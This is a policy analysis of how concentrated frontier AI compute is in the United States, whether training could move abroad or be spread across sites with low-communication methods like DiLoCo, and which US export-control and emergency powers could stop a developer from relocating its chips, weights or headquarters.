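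The Malaysian state of Johor shows how several governments can have power over the same computing capacity. Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Tencent operate there alongside Microsoft and Oracle, according to *Malaysia's data center boom* in Nikkei Asia. The trade publication BeBeez reports that DayOne, which runs data centers in Johor, has worked with Oracle to serve ByteDance. Malaysia can regulate the data center, the United States can give orders to Oracle, and China can give orders to ByteDance.

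### Who runs the data centers outside the United States

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often an American company runs a data center in another country. In 2024 they searched for projects in 193 countries, partly with an AI search tool, and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. For each they recorded the operator, meaning the company that ran the site or provided cloud services from it. Few projects disclosed their computing power, so they used the amount invested as a stand-in.

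American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects described as for AI, they operated 27%, which made up 56% of the value. Chinese companies operated projects worth 5% of the total value, though this figure is probably too low because information about China is poor. Projects with confirmed domestic operators made up 11% of the total value.

The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36% of the value, perhaps often because a planned site had not yet chosen one. If those sites follow the same pattern as the rest, the American share would be about 75%. The researchers asked whether each country had "sovereign compute projects", which probably turned up more government-backed schemes and fewer ordinary commercial ones than a full census would. Their data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the present building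 boom.

They then estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim authority over. They started with 54% for capacity on American soil and added 48% of the remaining 46%, for a total of 76%. The 54% comes from a market research firm and is the American share of hyperscale data center capacity, not of AI compute. Epoch AI puts the American share of AI compute at 72%. With that figure and the 56% of foreign AI projects that American companies operate, the total would be 88%. That is too high, because it assumes that American companies run half of China's AI data centers. If none of China's tenth of AI compute counts, the total is about 82%.

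A government can base its jurisdiction on a company's nationality as well as on a cluster's location. International law generally allows a state to regulate its own companies abroad, and the United States already does this for stored data under the CLOUD Act. An American developer that trained at Oracle's site in Indonesia might still be subject to American law, since Washington could order Oracle to keep records of the training or to refuse the customer. This power is mostly unused at present. The United States would need a rule for operators to enforce, and Richardson and colleagues expect that it would also have to negotiate with the host countries.

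Governments have limited control over foreign-run data centers on their territory. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) point out that a host country does not automatically control the models a foreign company trains there. It also depends on foreign suppliers for new chips. But it can tax the operator, inspect the site, insist on local partners and require that some data stay in the country. It has more influence over a company with billions of dollars sunk into local buildings than over one that serves its citizens from abroad.

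A small country that wanted to attract developers with light rules could therefore promise not to regulate them itself, but it could not guarantee that the operator's home government would do the same.

### Europe and other American allies

According to premise 1 of the concentration argument, the big clusters are in "the United States and allied states". The allied states currently add little. Europe's publicly reported major AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle alone, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They estimate that the EU has under 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute.

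Europe 2031 expects Europe to have about 2 GW of AI compute by the end of 2026, nearly twice New Carlisle's power capacity. Both estimates can be right if much of the European total is in small sites, since Europe 2031 counts everything above 10 megawatts and includes projects due to open this year. The comparison with New Carlisle, a single American site, matters more for training.

The gap is partly one of building speed. Stargate Abilene received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 by December. That same June, the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its AI Gigafactories, a plan for large public-private clusters, but a year later nobody had started building one.

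When the Carnegie report came out in June 2026, Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI cluster in operation. Australia has since gained the Melbourne site in the table, which has about 3% of the compute of Colossus 2. Government money is also concentrated. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed government-led investment in national AI capacity.

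### Compute and the strictness of rules

Regulatory arbitrage requires a place with both lighter rules and enough compute. Prabhakar and colleagues compared AI policy in seven countries and the EU as of August 2026, and their findings can be read alongside the estimates of compute.

| Jurisdiction | AI compute | Rules for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 72% of the world total since 2022 | No comprehensive federal statute; binding laws in some states |
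| China | About 10% since 2022 | Binding rules for services offered to the public |
| European Union | Under 5% | Binding AI Act |
| South Korea | No major known cluster as of June 2026 | Comprehensive AI statute |
| Japan | Small; its public ABCI 3.0 cluster has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips | Statute that relies on guidance and disclosure, without penalties for companies |
| United Kingdom | Small | Existing regulators, sector by sector |
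| Singapore | Small; much of its demand spills over into Johor | Mainly non-binding guidance |

The United States has by far the most AI computing capacity and one of the lighter national regimes for regulating AI. A European developer that moved its training to Texas would therefore get access to more chips and face fewer rules, although it would still have to follow the EU's AI Act to sell in Europe.

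An American developer would avoid few rules by training abroad, since there is no federal statute on frontier training and the state laws would mostly still apply. Japan, Britain and Singapore have few chips, but their rules are also not obviously lighter than the US federal ones. The shortage of clusters there is therefore probably not the reason American developers stay in the United States.

The United States already had about 70% of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset at the start of 2019, years before any of the frontier AI laws, so its lead shouldn't be credited to light rules. Pilz and colleagues attribute the lead to the American companies that dominated cloud computing and AI development. Within the country, rules on building and power may matter more than AI laws for where companies put clusters. Most leading developers have their headquarters in California,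 but the five states with the most large sites in Epoch AI's database are Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa.

Defenders of the concentration argument can reply that it was always about what would happen if the United States adopted strict rules, such as licensing for large training runs. They would say that concentration gives the country room to regulate training without driving it abroad. That is plausible but untested. Even Executive Order 14110 mainly required developers to submit reports, which gave them little reason to move a cluster.

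Frontier training's continued presence in America is therefore weak evidence of how strong the barrier is, because developers may have had no wish to leave. A developer might also want to leave a country with light AI laws if its government were unpredictable. The Austrian politicians who offered Anthropic a home, for example, were promising stability.

The locations of sites now under construction are weak evidence about what companies expect. A developer that feared strict federal rules on training within a few years might pay for a large foreign cluster now as insurance. But the biggest projects due by 2028 are in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee. Their backers may think such rules are unlikely, or that the US government could stop them from using a foreign cluster.

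## Could a frontier training run fit abroad, or be spread across borders?

At least one site outside the United States already has enough chips for a training run larger than any that researchers have documented. But a frontier developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving users, and together these take far more computing than the final training run. No site outside the United States has nearly enough chips for all three.

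### How many chips one run needs

The number of chips needed depends on how large the run is, how fast each chip works, how much of that speed the developer gets and how long the developer is willing to train. Suppose the run takes 10²⁷ operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* gives a planned site's capacity in both H100e and operations per second, which implies about 2×10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100e in 8-bit arithmetic. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose the developer gets 35% of that speed and trains for 100 days.

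- Each H100e does 2×10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 7×10¹⁴ useful operations per second.
- 100 days are 100 × 86,400 = 8.64×10⁶ seconds.
- Over the whole run, each H100e does 7×10¹⁴ × 8.64×10⁶ ≈ 6×10²¹ operations.
- The run therefore needs 10²⁷ ÷ (6×10²¹) ≈ 170,000 H100e.

The number roughly doubles, to 330,000, if the developer trains in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than 8-bit but about half as fast. Many developers use 16-bit, and among the Chinese models Denain and Wu studied, only MiniMax-M2 was trained in 8-bit.

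A utilisation of 35% may also be too high, since it is the top of the 15–35% range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At 15%, the 8-bit run would need nearly 390,000 H100e.

A developer could use fewer chips by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. A nine-month run would need about 60,000 H100e.

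The size of the largest runs in 2026 is much harder to estimate because the companies don't publish it. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run used about 5×10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4 to December 2026 gives about 5×10²⁷ operations.

That could easily be too high. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that there is little data on closed models after early 2025, and at least one prominent model broke the pattern. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations of pre-training to continue the trend, but it did not. But the hardware for a run of 5×10²⁷ operations exists. On the same assumptions,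 Colossus 2 in Memphis could do almost 9×10²⁷ operations in 100 days.

| Run | Operations | H100e for 100 days, 8-bit | H100e for 100 days, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, the largest known | 5×10²⁶ | 83,000 | 170,000 |
| Worked example | 10²⁷ | 170,000 | 330,000 |
| Trend extended to December 2026 | 5×10²⁷ | 830,000 | 1,700,000 |

### Foreign sites that are large enough

The DayOne site at Nusajaya in Malaysia, with about 584,000 H100e, could handle the worked example at either precision. It could also complete the run of 5×10²⁷ operations in about 140 days using 8-bit arithmetic. A repeat of Grok 4's run in 8-bit would also fit at Huawei's Horinger site in China, which has around 100,000 H100e. It would barely fit at Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia, which has 84,000.

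Epoch AI also projects that Stargate UAE, which had no working chips in mid-November, will open this month with the equivalent of 253,000 H100 chips and reach about two million in early 2028.

There may be other large foreign clusters that Epoch AI's explorer doesn't include. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September 2026 that the explorer covered 44% of the world's AI compute, and it has added 13 sites since.

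All this assumes that one developer could use a whole site for a single training run, which is uncertain for Nusajaya. Its current customers would have to leave, or their contracts would have to expire. But a developer with enough money can sometimes take over a very large cluster that someone else was using. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus site, about 300,000 H100e.

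A site that is big enough today may soon be too small. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, the equivalent run in December 2027 would take Nusajaya about two years at its present size. The largest single sites are growing more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or a little more than tripled each year. The two trends can't both continue for long if developers keep each run on one site and finish it in a few months. Either training runs will grow more slowly, which would help smaller countries, or developers will start linking sites.

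### The final run is a small part of the work

Premise 1 of the concentration argument looks weak if "frontier training" means only the final run, but it is much stronger if the term also covers the experiments before it.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its median estimates for the other leading developers were 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under a million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. All five estimates exceed Nusajaya's total computing power.

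OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between R&D and running models for users. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year and $2.7 billion on serving users, according to Epoch AI, so R&D made up around 60% of the total.

Half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e gives about 870,000 for R&D. If final training runs still took a tenth of R&D compute, as they did of R&D spending in 2024, they would use the equivalent of about 87,000 H100e running all year, leaving about 780,000 for other research. This is a rough estimate because it applies one year's share of spending to the next year's stock of chips.

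The totals have also grown since. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to roughly quadruple again in 2026. If OpenAI's compute did, and the share going to R&D stayed the same, its R&D alone would now use about 3.5 million H100e, or six times what Nusajaya has. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

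OpenAI had about 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five leading developers together probably had less than half. In principle, this leaves plenty for a developer that wants to move abroad. But much of the rest is under long-term contracts, and most of it is in the United States.

Experiments are easier to place than a final run in one respect, because most are small and a developer could spread them over dozens of ordinary clusters. If the developer moved only the final run, its home government could extend the law to the experiments, and the developer would then have to find room abroad for all its R&D.

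A developer behind the frontier might need less computing power. Denain and Wu suggest that such companies can skip many experiments because they learn which ideas work from publications, rumours and the leading models' answers. MiniMax spends a relatively high share on final runs, which fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai's lower share fits much less well. If the explanation is right, a country with a few large clusters could host a developer behind the frontier long before it could host a leading one.

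### Linking campuses with fibre

A developer that can't find one large site abroad could try to use several. The usual method is data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model, and the sites combine their results after every batch, as the chips within a cluster do.

Epoch AI used the hypothetical 100-day run described earlier, with an update about every five seconds, to test whether this would be practical. The run would use 10 gigawatts spread across 23 sites next to gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of fibre. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, the sites would have to finish each exchange within a quarter of a second. Light takes only 24 milliseconds to travel that distance in fibre, so the main difficulty is the amount of data the sites must exchange.

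The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, far more than any model whose size is public, and would need links carrying 6 petabits (6×10¹⁵ bits) per second. Epoch AI estimates that the whole fibre network would cost $410 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centers, which would be roughly $90 billion, not counting servers.

Developers already spread training across sites on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes groups of Google campuses around Omaha and Columbus, each of which the research firm SemiAnalysis counts as a single AI supercomputer. Microsoft is building a network to train across regions.

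These are all projects of one company, and mostly within one country, but the physical limits are the same across a border. A network spanning a thousand kilometres could link sites in several European countries. Nusajaya and Oracle's Batam site are less than 100 km apart, on either side of Singapore, so a developer that could rent both would have about 670,000 H100e in two countries.

Spreading a training run across an ocean is harder. The MAREA cable between the United States and Spain can carry 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of what each link in Epoch AI's imagined network needs. Sending one update for the 72-trillion-parameter model through it would take about six seconds, longer than it would take to process the batch. For a model of 2 trillion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, it would take about 0.16 seconds, but only if the developer had the entire cable to itself.

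Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus wherever they can get enough power for one. Splitting a training run across sites adds links that can fail, and each site needs its own permits. A single campus could also use better training methods that need more communication between chips, if any are invented. Putting the sites in different countries would make most of these problems worse.

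### Training with less communication

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a training method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, greatly reduces the need for fast links between sites. Each site trains alone for many steps, and the sites share results only occasionally instead of after every batch.

Suppose M sites start with the same weights, θ. Each site m takes H steps on its own data and ends with slightly different weights, θₘ. It then reports the difference, θ − θₘ. The system averages these differences:

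Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

A second training program, called the outer optimiser, uses Δ to update θ, and every site resumes training from the new weights. With H = 500, the sites communicate 500 times less often than in ordinary training, but their weights diverge between exchanges, so the result differs.

According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), DiLoCo's inventors found only a small loss of quality with as many as 500 steps between exchanges. Later versions send each number in 4 bits instead of 32, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while the chips keep working. With 4-bit numbers, it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

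These versions still made every site wait for the slowest one. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues removed that requirement. A central program collects whatever updates have arrived, allows a short grace period for late ones, and gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more data. A site that fails can rejoin later.

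The researchers trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (pieces of text and images), using eight separate groups of chips. It averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. They got similar results with models of up to 9 billion parameters. Douillard reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centers can provide.

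These are small models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the 5-billion-parameter run used about 3×10²² operations, around 1/17,000 of Grok 4's. The main technical uncertainty is whether the method works as well at frontier scale. Epoch AI calculates from a 2025 study of DiLoCo by Charles and colleagues that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much for the same quality. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) emphasises a more favourable finding from the same study, that the method works better as models grow and in some settings beats ordinary training.

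A move would still be possible on the pessimistic reading. With the 1.5-fold penalty, the worked example would need about 250,000 H100e, or 31,000 at each of eight sites. CoreWeave's site in Norway and Firmus's in Melbourne are both larger than that. But a developer would have to rent eight such sites at once, and they would cover only one final run, not its whole research programme.

If a run were spread over several countries using Decoupled DiLoCo, no single host government could stop it by closing a data center, because training can continue after losing a site. But every site holds a full copy of the weights, so any host government could seize the unfinished model, and a thief would have eight sites to target instead of one.

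Post-training is easier to spread out than pre-training. Much of it now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and a program rewards the better attempts. Separate machines can generate these attempts with copies of the model that are a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for each other. Prime Intellect, a company that organises decentralised training, post-trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way on more than 800 machines. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights.

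Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that large clusters would become a weaker point of control as developers improved their models by means other than ever larger pre-training runs. Developers have made that shift, but it hasn't reduced their demand for chips, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth shows, and the largest sites have kept getting larger. The share of the work that has to be in one place does seem to have changed.

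### The largest decentralised runs so far

Several groups have trained models over the ordinary internet, using computers owned by different people. These runs are the best evidence of how far training can spread today.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate operations | Size relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3×10²³ | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5×10²³ | 1/1,000 |
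| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7×10²⁰ | 1/760,000 |

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest of these training runs. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and a blockchain system scored each participant's updates to keep out cheats and freeloaders. Participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold. About 20 took part, according to Clark in *ImportAI 449*, who thinks the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned now. On standard tests, it scored about the same as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens in an ordinary data center.

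Orion-100B has more parameters but was only a test of the system. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that it ran for about two days on 48 older chips in five American data centers. Each chip held only part of the model, so no participant had the full weights. This design would partly solve the problem of a host country seizing the weights, but it requires the chips to communicate constantly during training.

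Two other projects were smaller than they sound. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reported pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, but the run lasted only 4,000 steps and the slow connection was simulated, according to the company 0G. Pluralis used more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips around the world, but its model had only 7.5 billion parameters.

Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralised training runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that the growth would last that long. Covenant-72B supports this doubt because it used less than twice as much compute as Consilience, although it came out early in the year and a larger run may have followed.

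Epoch AI was doubtful because volunteers and small companies can't gather enough chips. It thought the bandwidth problem was probably solvable, even at frontier scale. A large developer that wanted to leave the United States would have plenty of money and no need to rely on strangers' computers. It would rent a handful of large foreign sites and link them with the same methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* rightly separates training by one company across its own data centers from training by a community over the internet. The small size of the community runs is weak evidence of what a company with tens of billions of dollars could do.

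Frontier companies have had no reason to spread a training run across borders, since they can build more efficient clusters at home. A strict American law on large training runs would give them a reason to do so.

### Last year's capability on a smaller cluster

Reaching a given level of ability also takes less compute as developers find better training methods and data. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, a model that took 10²⁷ operations this year would take about 3.3×10²⁶ next year. That would need about 55,000 H100e for 100 days, which is close to the size of the Norwegian site. The year after, it would need about 18,000 for the same period, well below the site's size.

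Frontier training runs quickly become ordinary. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2×10²⁵ operations to train, which about 7,000 H100e could do in 100 days at 16-bit precision. By December 2025, the largest data center could complete more than 20 such runs every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

Epoch AI goes further and expects new frontier capabilities to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. It bases this forecast on how soon open models that run on a personal computer catch up with the frontier. Such a model may still have needed a very large cluster to train, and its developer may have learned a lot from a more expensive model. The forecast therefore supports the claim that capabilities spread more than the claim that small countries can produce them from scratch.

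Developers with the most computing power benefit from better methods too. One with a million H100e can use the same improvements to train a stronger model, so a company that moved to a smaller foreign cluster would probably fall behind its competitors even as its own models improved. This would seriously hurt a company that sells access to the best model available. It would matter much less to one that only wants to build a model with a particular ability, including a dangerous one, and can wait a year or two.

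Fixed legal thresholds for regulating AI models are well below the frontier. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which needs only about 1,700 H100e for 100 days. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶, which needs about 17,000 H100e for the same period. All the foreign sites mentioned above could train a model that large. Developers could therefore find the chips abroad for most of the range these laws cover, but the laws remain effective because they mostly don't depend on where training happens.

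### Data centers in orbit or at sea

A developer might hope to avoid national law altogether by putting a cluster in space or in international waters. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. Only a state involved in the launch can register the object. An American company that launched its satellites from Florida would therefore remain under American law.

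The engineering is also at an early stage. In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100. Based on Stargate UAE's projected power use, the 170,000 H100e in the worked example would need about 130 megawatts. The International Space Station's solar arrays produce well under one megawatt.

Putting a cluster on a ship would give a developer more choice of rules, because a ship on the high seas is generally under the exclusive jurisdiction of the country where it is registered. Shipowners have long registered in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly for their lighter rules. A floating cluster could do the same if it had enough power and a good data connection. It would have to keep moving or stay far from land, because coastal states control fixed installations up to 200 nautical miles from their shores. The United States could still regulate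 an American company that owned the ship or trained models on it.

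## Can the United States stop a developer or its chips from leaving?

The US government could probably stop a frontier developer from leaving, because a president can restrict exports of chips and model weights without asking Congress. As of December 2026, it has mostly not used this power to block moves to allied countries. For example, an American company can generally ship its AI chips from Texas to Norway without a licence.

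### How the export rules work

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country or change hands abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency within the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. A company that wants to send AI chips somewhere has to work through these steps:

1. Check whether the EAR cover the chips. They cover everything in the United States and American goods anywhere. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover advanced chips that a foreign factory makes with certain American technology, software or equipment.
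2. Check whether the move is an export, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country. All of these can need a licence.
3. Find the chip's category. The strictest controls apply to data center chips roughly as powerful as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model, or better.
4. Check whether the destination, the recipient or the intended use requires a licence.

The foreign direct product rule matters because most advanced chips come from Taiwan. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of them. The EAR cover a TSMC chip bound for a data center in Norway, even if it never enters the United States, because TSMC uses American equipment and software. The US government can therefore require a licence for the shipment, though coverage alone doesn't mean one is needed. The latest changes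 to the EAR, in November 2026, kept this worldwide reach, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A developer that moves its own chips abroad is exporting them, even if it sells nothing. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that the Export Administration Regulations do not apply to providing computing power over the internet, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent remote access to them in Malaysia.

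An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, or 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed.

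This control does not restrict American or European developers that rent space at the same sites, and it might help them by freeing up chips. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or face export restrictions, and any that drop those customers will have chips to rent to someone else. It is hard to predict how many will drop them, partly because the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run.

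### Which destinations need a licence

For almost two years, the written rules were much stricter than the ones BIS enforced. From January 2025, the EAR required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, so on paper a company needed permission to build a cluster in Norway.

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a Commerce Department rule published in the Federal Register in July 2026, describes the actual policy. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforced the requirement only for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever they operated. Group D:5 contains the arms-embargoed countries, while D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national security or missile concerns, such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. Even there, BIS made exceptions for some favoured partners.

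Exporters were unsure for a year whether the control on Chinese-owned companies outside China still applied. It dated from November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A later rule moved it to a different part of the EAR, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in guidance that the 2023 control had applied all along.

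The November 2026 rule removed the worldwide requirement from the text. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips to others. Chips going to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports them. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

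An American company therefore faces a lower barrier in Malaysia or Indonesia than a Japanese or French one. Oracle could enlarge its site in Batam without a licence. Epoch AI has not identified the owner of the chips at Nusajaya. If the owner is not American, it would need a licence to add more.

The exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a developer would keep it after moving only its training to Indonesia, but would lose it after also moving its headquarters to Europe.

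The table separates what a developer needs today from what the US government could add. It leaves out the United Arab Emirates, which has had its own arrangement since July 2026.

| What the developer does | What it needs in December 2026 | What Washington could add |
|---|---|---|
| Ships chips from Texas to Norway, Britain or Japan | Generally no licence | A licence requirement for that country |
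| Buys chips for its own site in Malaysia or Indonesia, with US headquarters | No licence, but the exporter must report | An end to the exemption |
| Does the same with headquarters in Europe | A licence | A policy of refusing licences |
| Rents a cluster that already exists abroad | Generally no licence | An order to the cloud company or the developer |
| Sends model weights to an allied country | Generally no licence | An order covering that model |
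| Moves its headquarters and money | No export licence for the money or the headquarters as such | An emergency order blocking the transactions |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The worldwide licence requirement came from the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. This rule is the closest the United States has come to telling companies how much of their compute they must keep at home. The Biden administration put it into effect on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, and most companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

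Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Norway and Japan, could get chips freely. China and other arms-embargoed countries could get none. The remaining countries, which made up most of the world, could get chips on conditions. A buyer in one of these countries could get up to about 1,700 H100s with little formality, and ordinary licences could cover roughly 50,000 per country. A company that wanted more had to become a "validated end user", which meant meeting security standards and accounting for its chips twice a year.

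A large American cloud company could apply for a universal version of this status, which would let it build throughout the middle group under a single authorisation. The limits on location were conditions of that status:

- At least 50% of the company's AI compute had to be in the United States.
- At least 75% had to be in the United States and the 18 partner countries together.
- No more than 7% could be in any one country outside that group.

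A company with 2 million H100e would have had to keep a million in the United States and could have put up to 140,000 in Malaysia. To own a site there as large as Nusajaya (584,000 H100e), it would have needed more than 8 million H100e in total, which is over half of all the AI compute that companies had received worldwide when Epoch AI launched its site database.

Even the strictest American rule on the location of compute would have left a developer free to move to a close ally. Redwood Research describes the rule as requiring companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States, but that requirement applied only to companies with universal status. A company that built only in the United States and partner countries did not need this status, so it could have put most of its chips in Norway or Britain.

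The rule also created the first export control specifically for model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights, and it had broad exemptions.

The chip industry and some American allies protested against the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed it 18 months later, in the November 2026 rule, which also removed the entry for model weights from the control list. Nothing has replaced the Diffusion Rule's limit on the share of compute that a company can keep abroad.

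### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The US government has restricted particular models even without a standing control on weights. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for every customer that night.

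The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it saw had found only minor software flaws that were already known. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. Xinhua reported in *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) that Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

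The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier position, which Wiley Rein describes, that a company is not exporting software when foreigners use it on an American server without receiving any code. Anthropic's customers had used the models this way.

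For a developer that trains abroad, an order like this would be more damaging than a licence requirement for chips. Even if the developer had a full cluster running in Norway, its Norwegian engineers, or the foreign staff at its headquarters, could lose access to the model. The government could issue the order after the developer had paid for the cluster.

### Redwood Research's argument

Redwood Research made its case before the order to Anthropic, so the order is a useful check on its reasoning. It assumes that a developer wants to escape the US government's control entirely, and therefore has to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. The argument has four parts:

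1. The president can use export controls to keep the company's chips in the country.
2. The president can use emergency economic powers to block the money, contracts and weights as well.
3. The company depends so heavily on its American assets that it would lose its competitive position if it left them behind.
4. The government, with public support, would want to use these powers.

The conclusion is that major American developers will stay for the foreseeable future and can't credibly threaten to leave. Redwood Research adds that stopping a company from leaving would be much easier than nationalising it, since a president generally can't seize private property without Congress's consent.

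### Would the legal powers survive in court?

The export powers look legally secure. Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally makes agencies consult the public before changing a rule and lets companies challenge arbitrary decisions. BIS's November 2026 rule took effect three days after it was filed. A company challenging such a rule would mostly have to argue that it was unconstitutional or went beyond the statute.

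Those arguments sometimes work. Anthropic has been in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use Claude. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one of the government's designations of the company as a supply-chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law. A developer that criticised the government and then tried to leave could raise the same defence, but couldn't count on it succeeding.

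According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States if a data center abroad changes what it does with them, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. BIS wrote that provision for data centers serving Chinese companies, and it could write a similar one for data centers that host a departing American developer.

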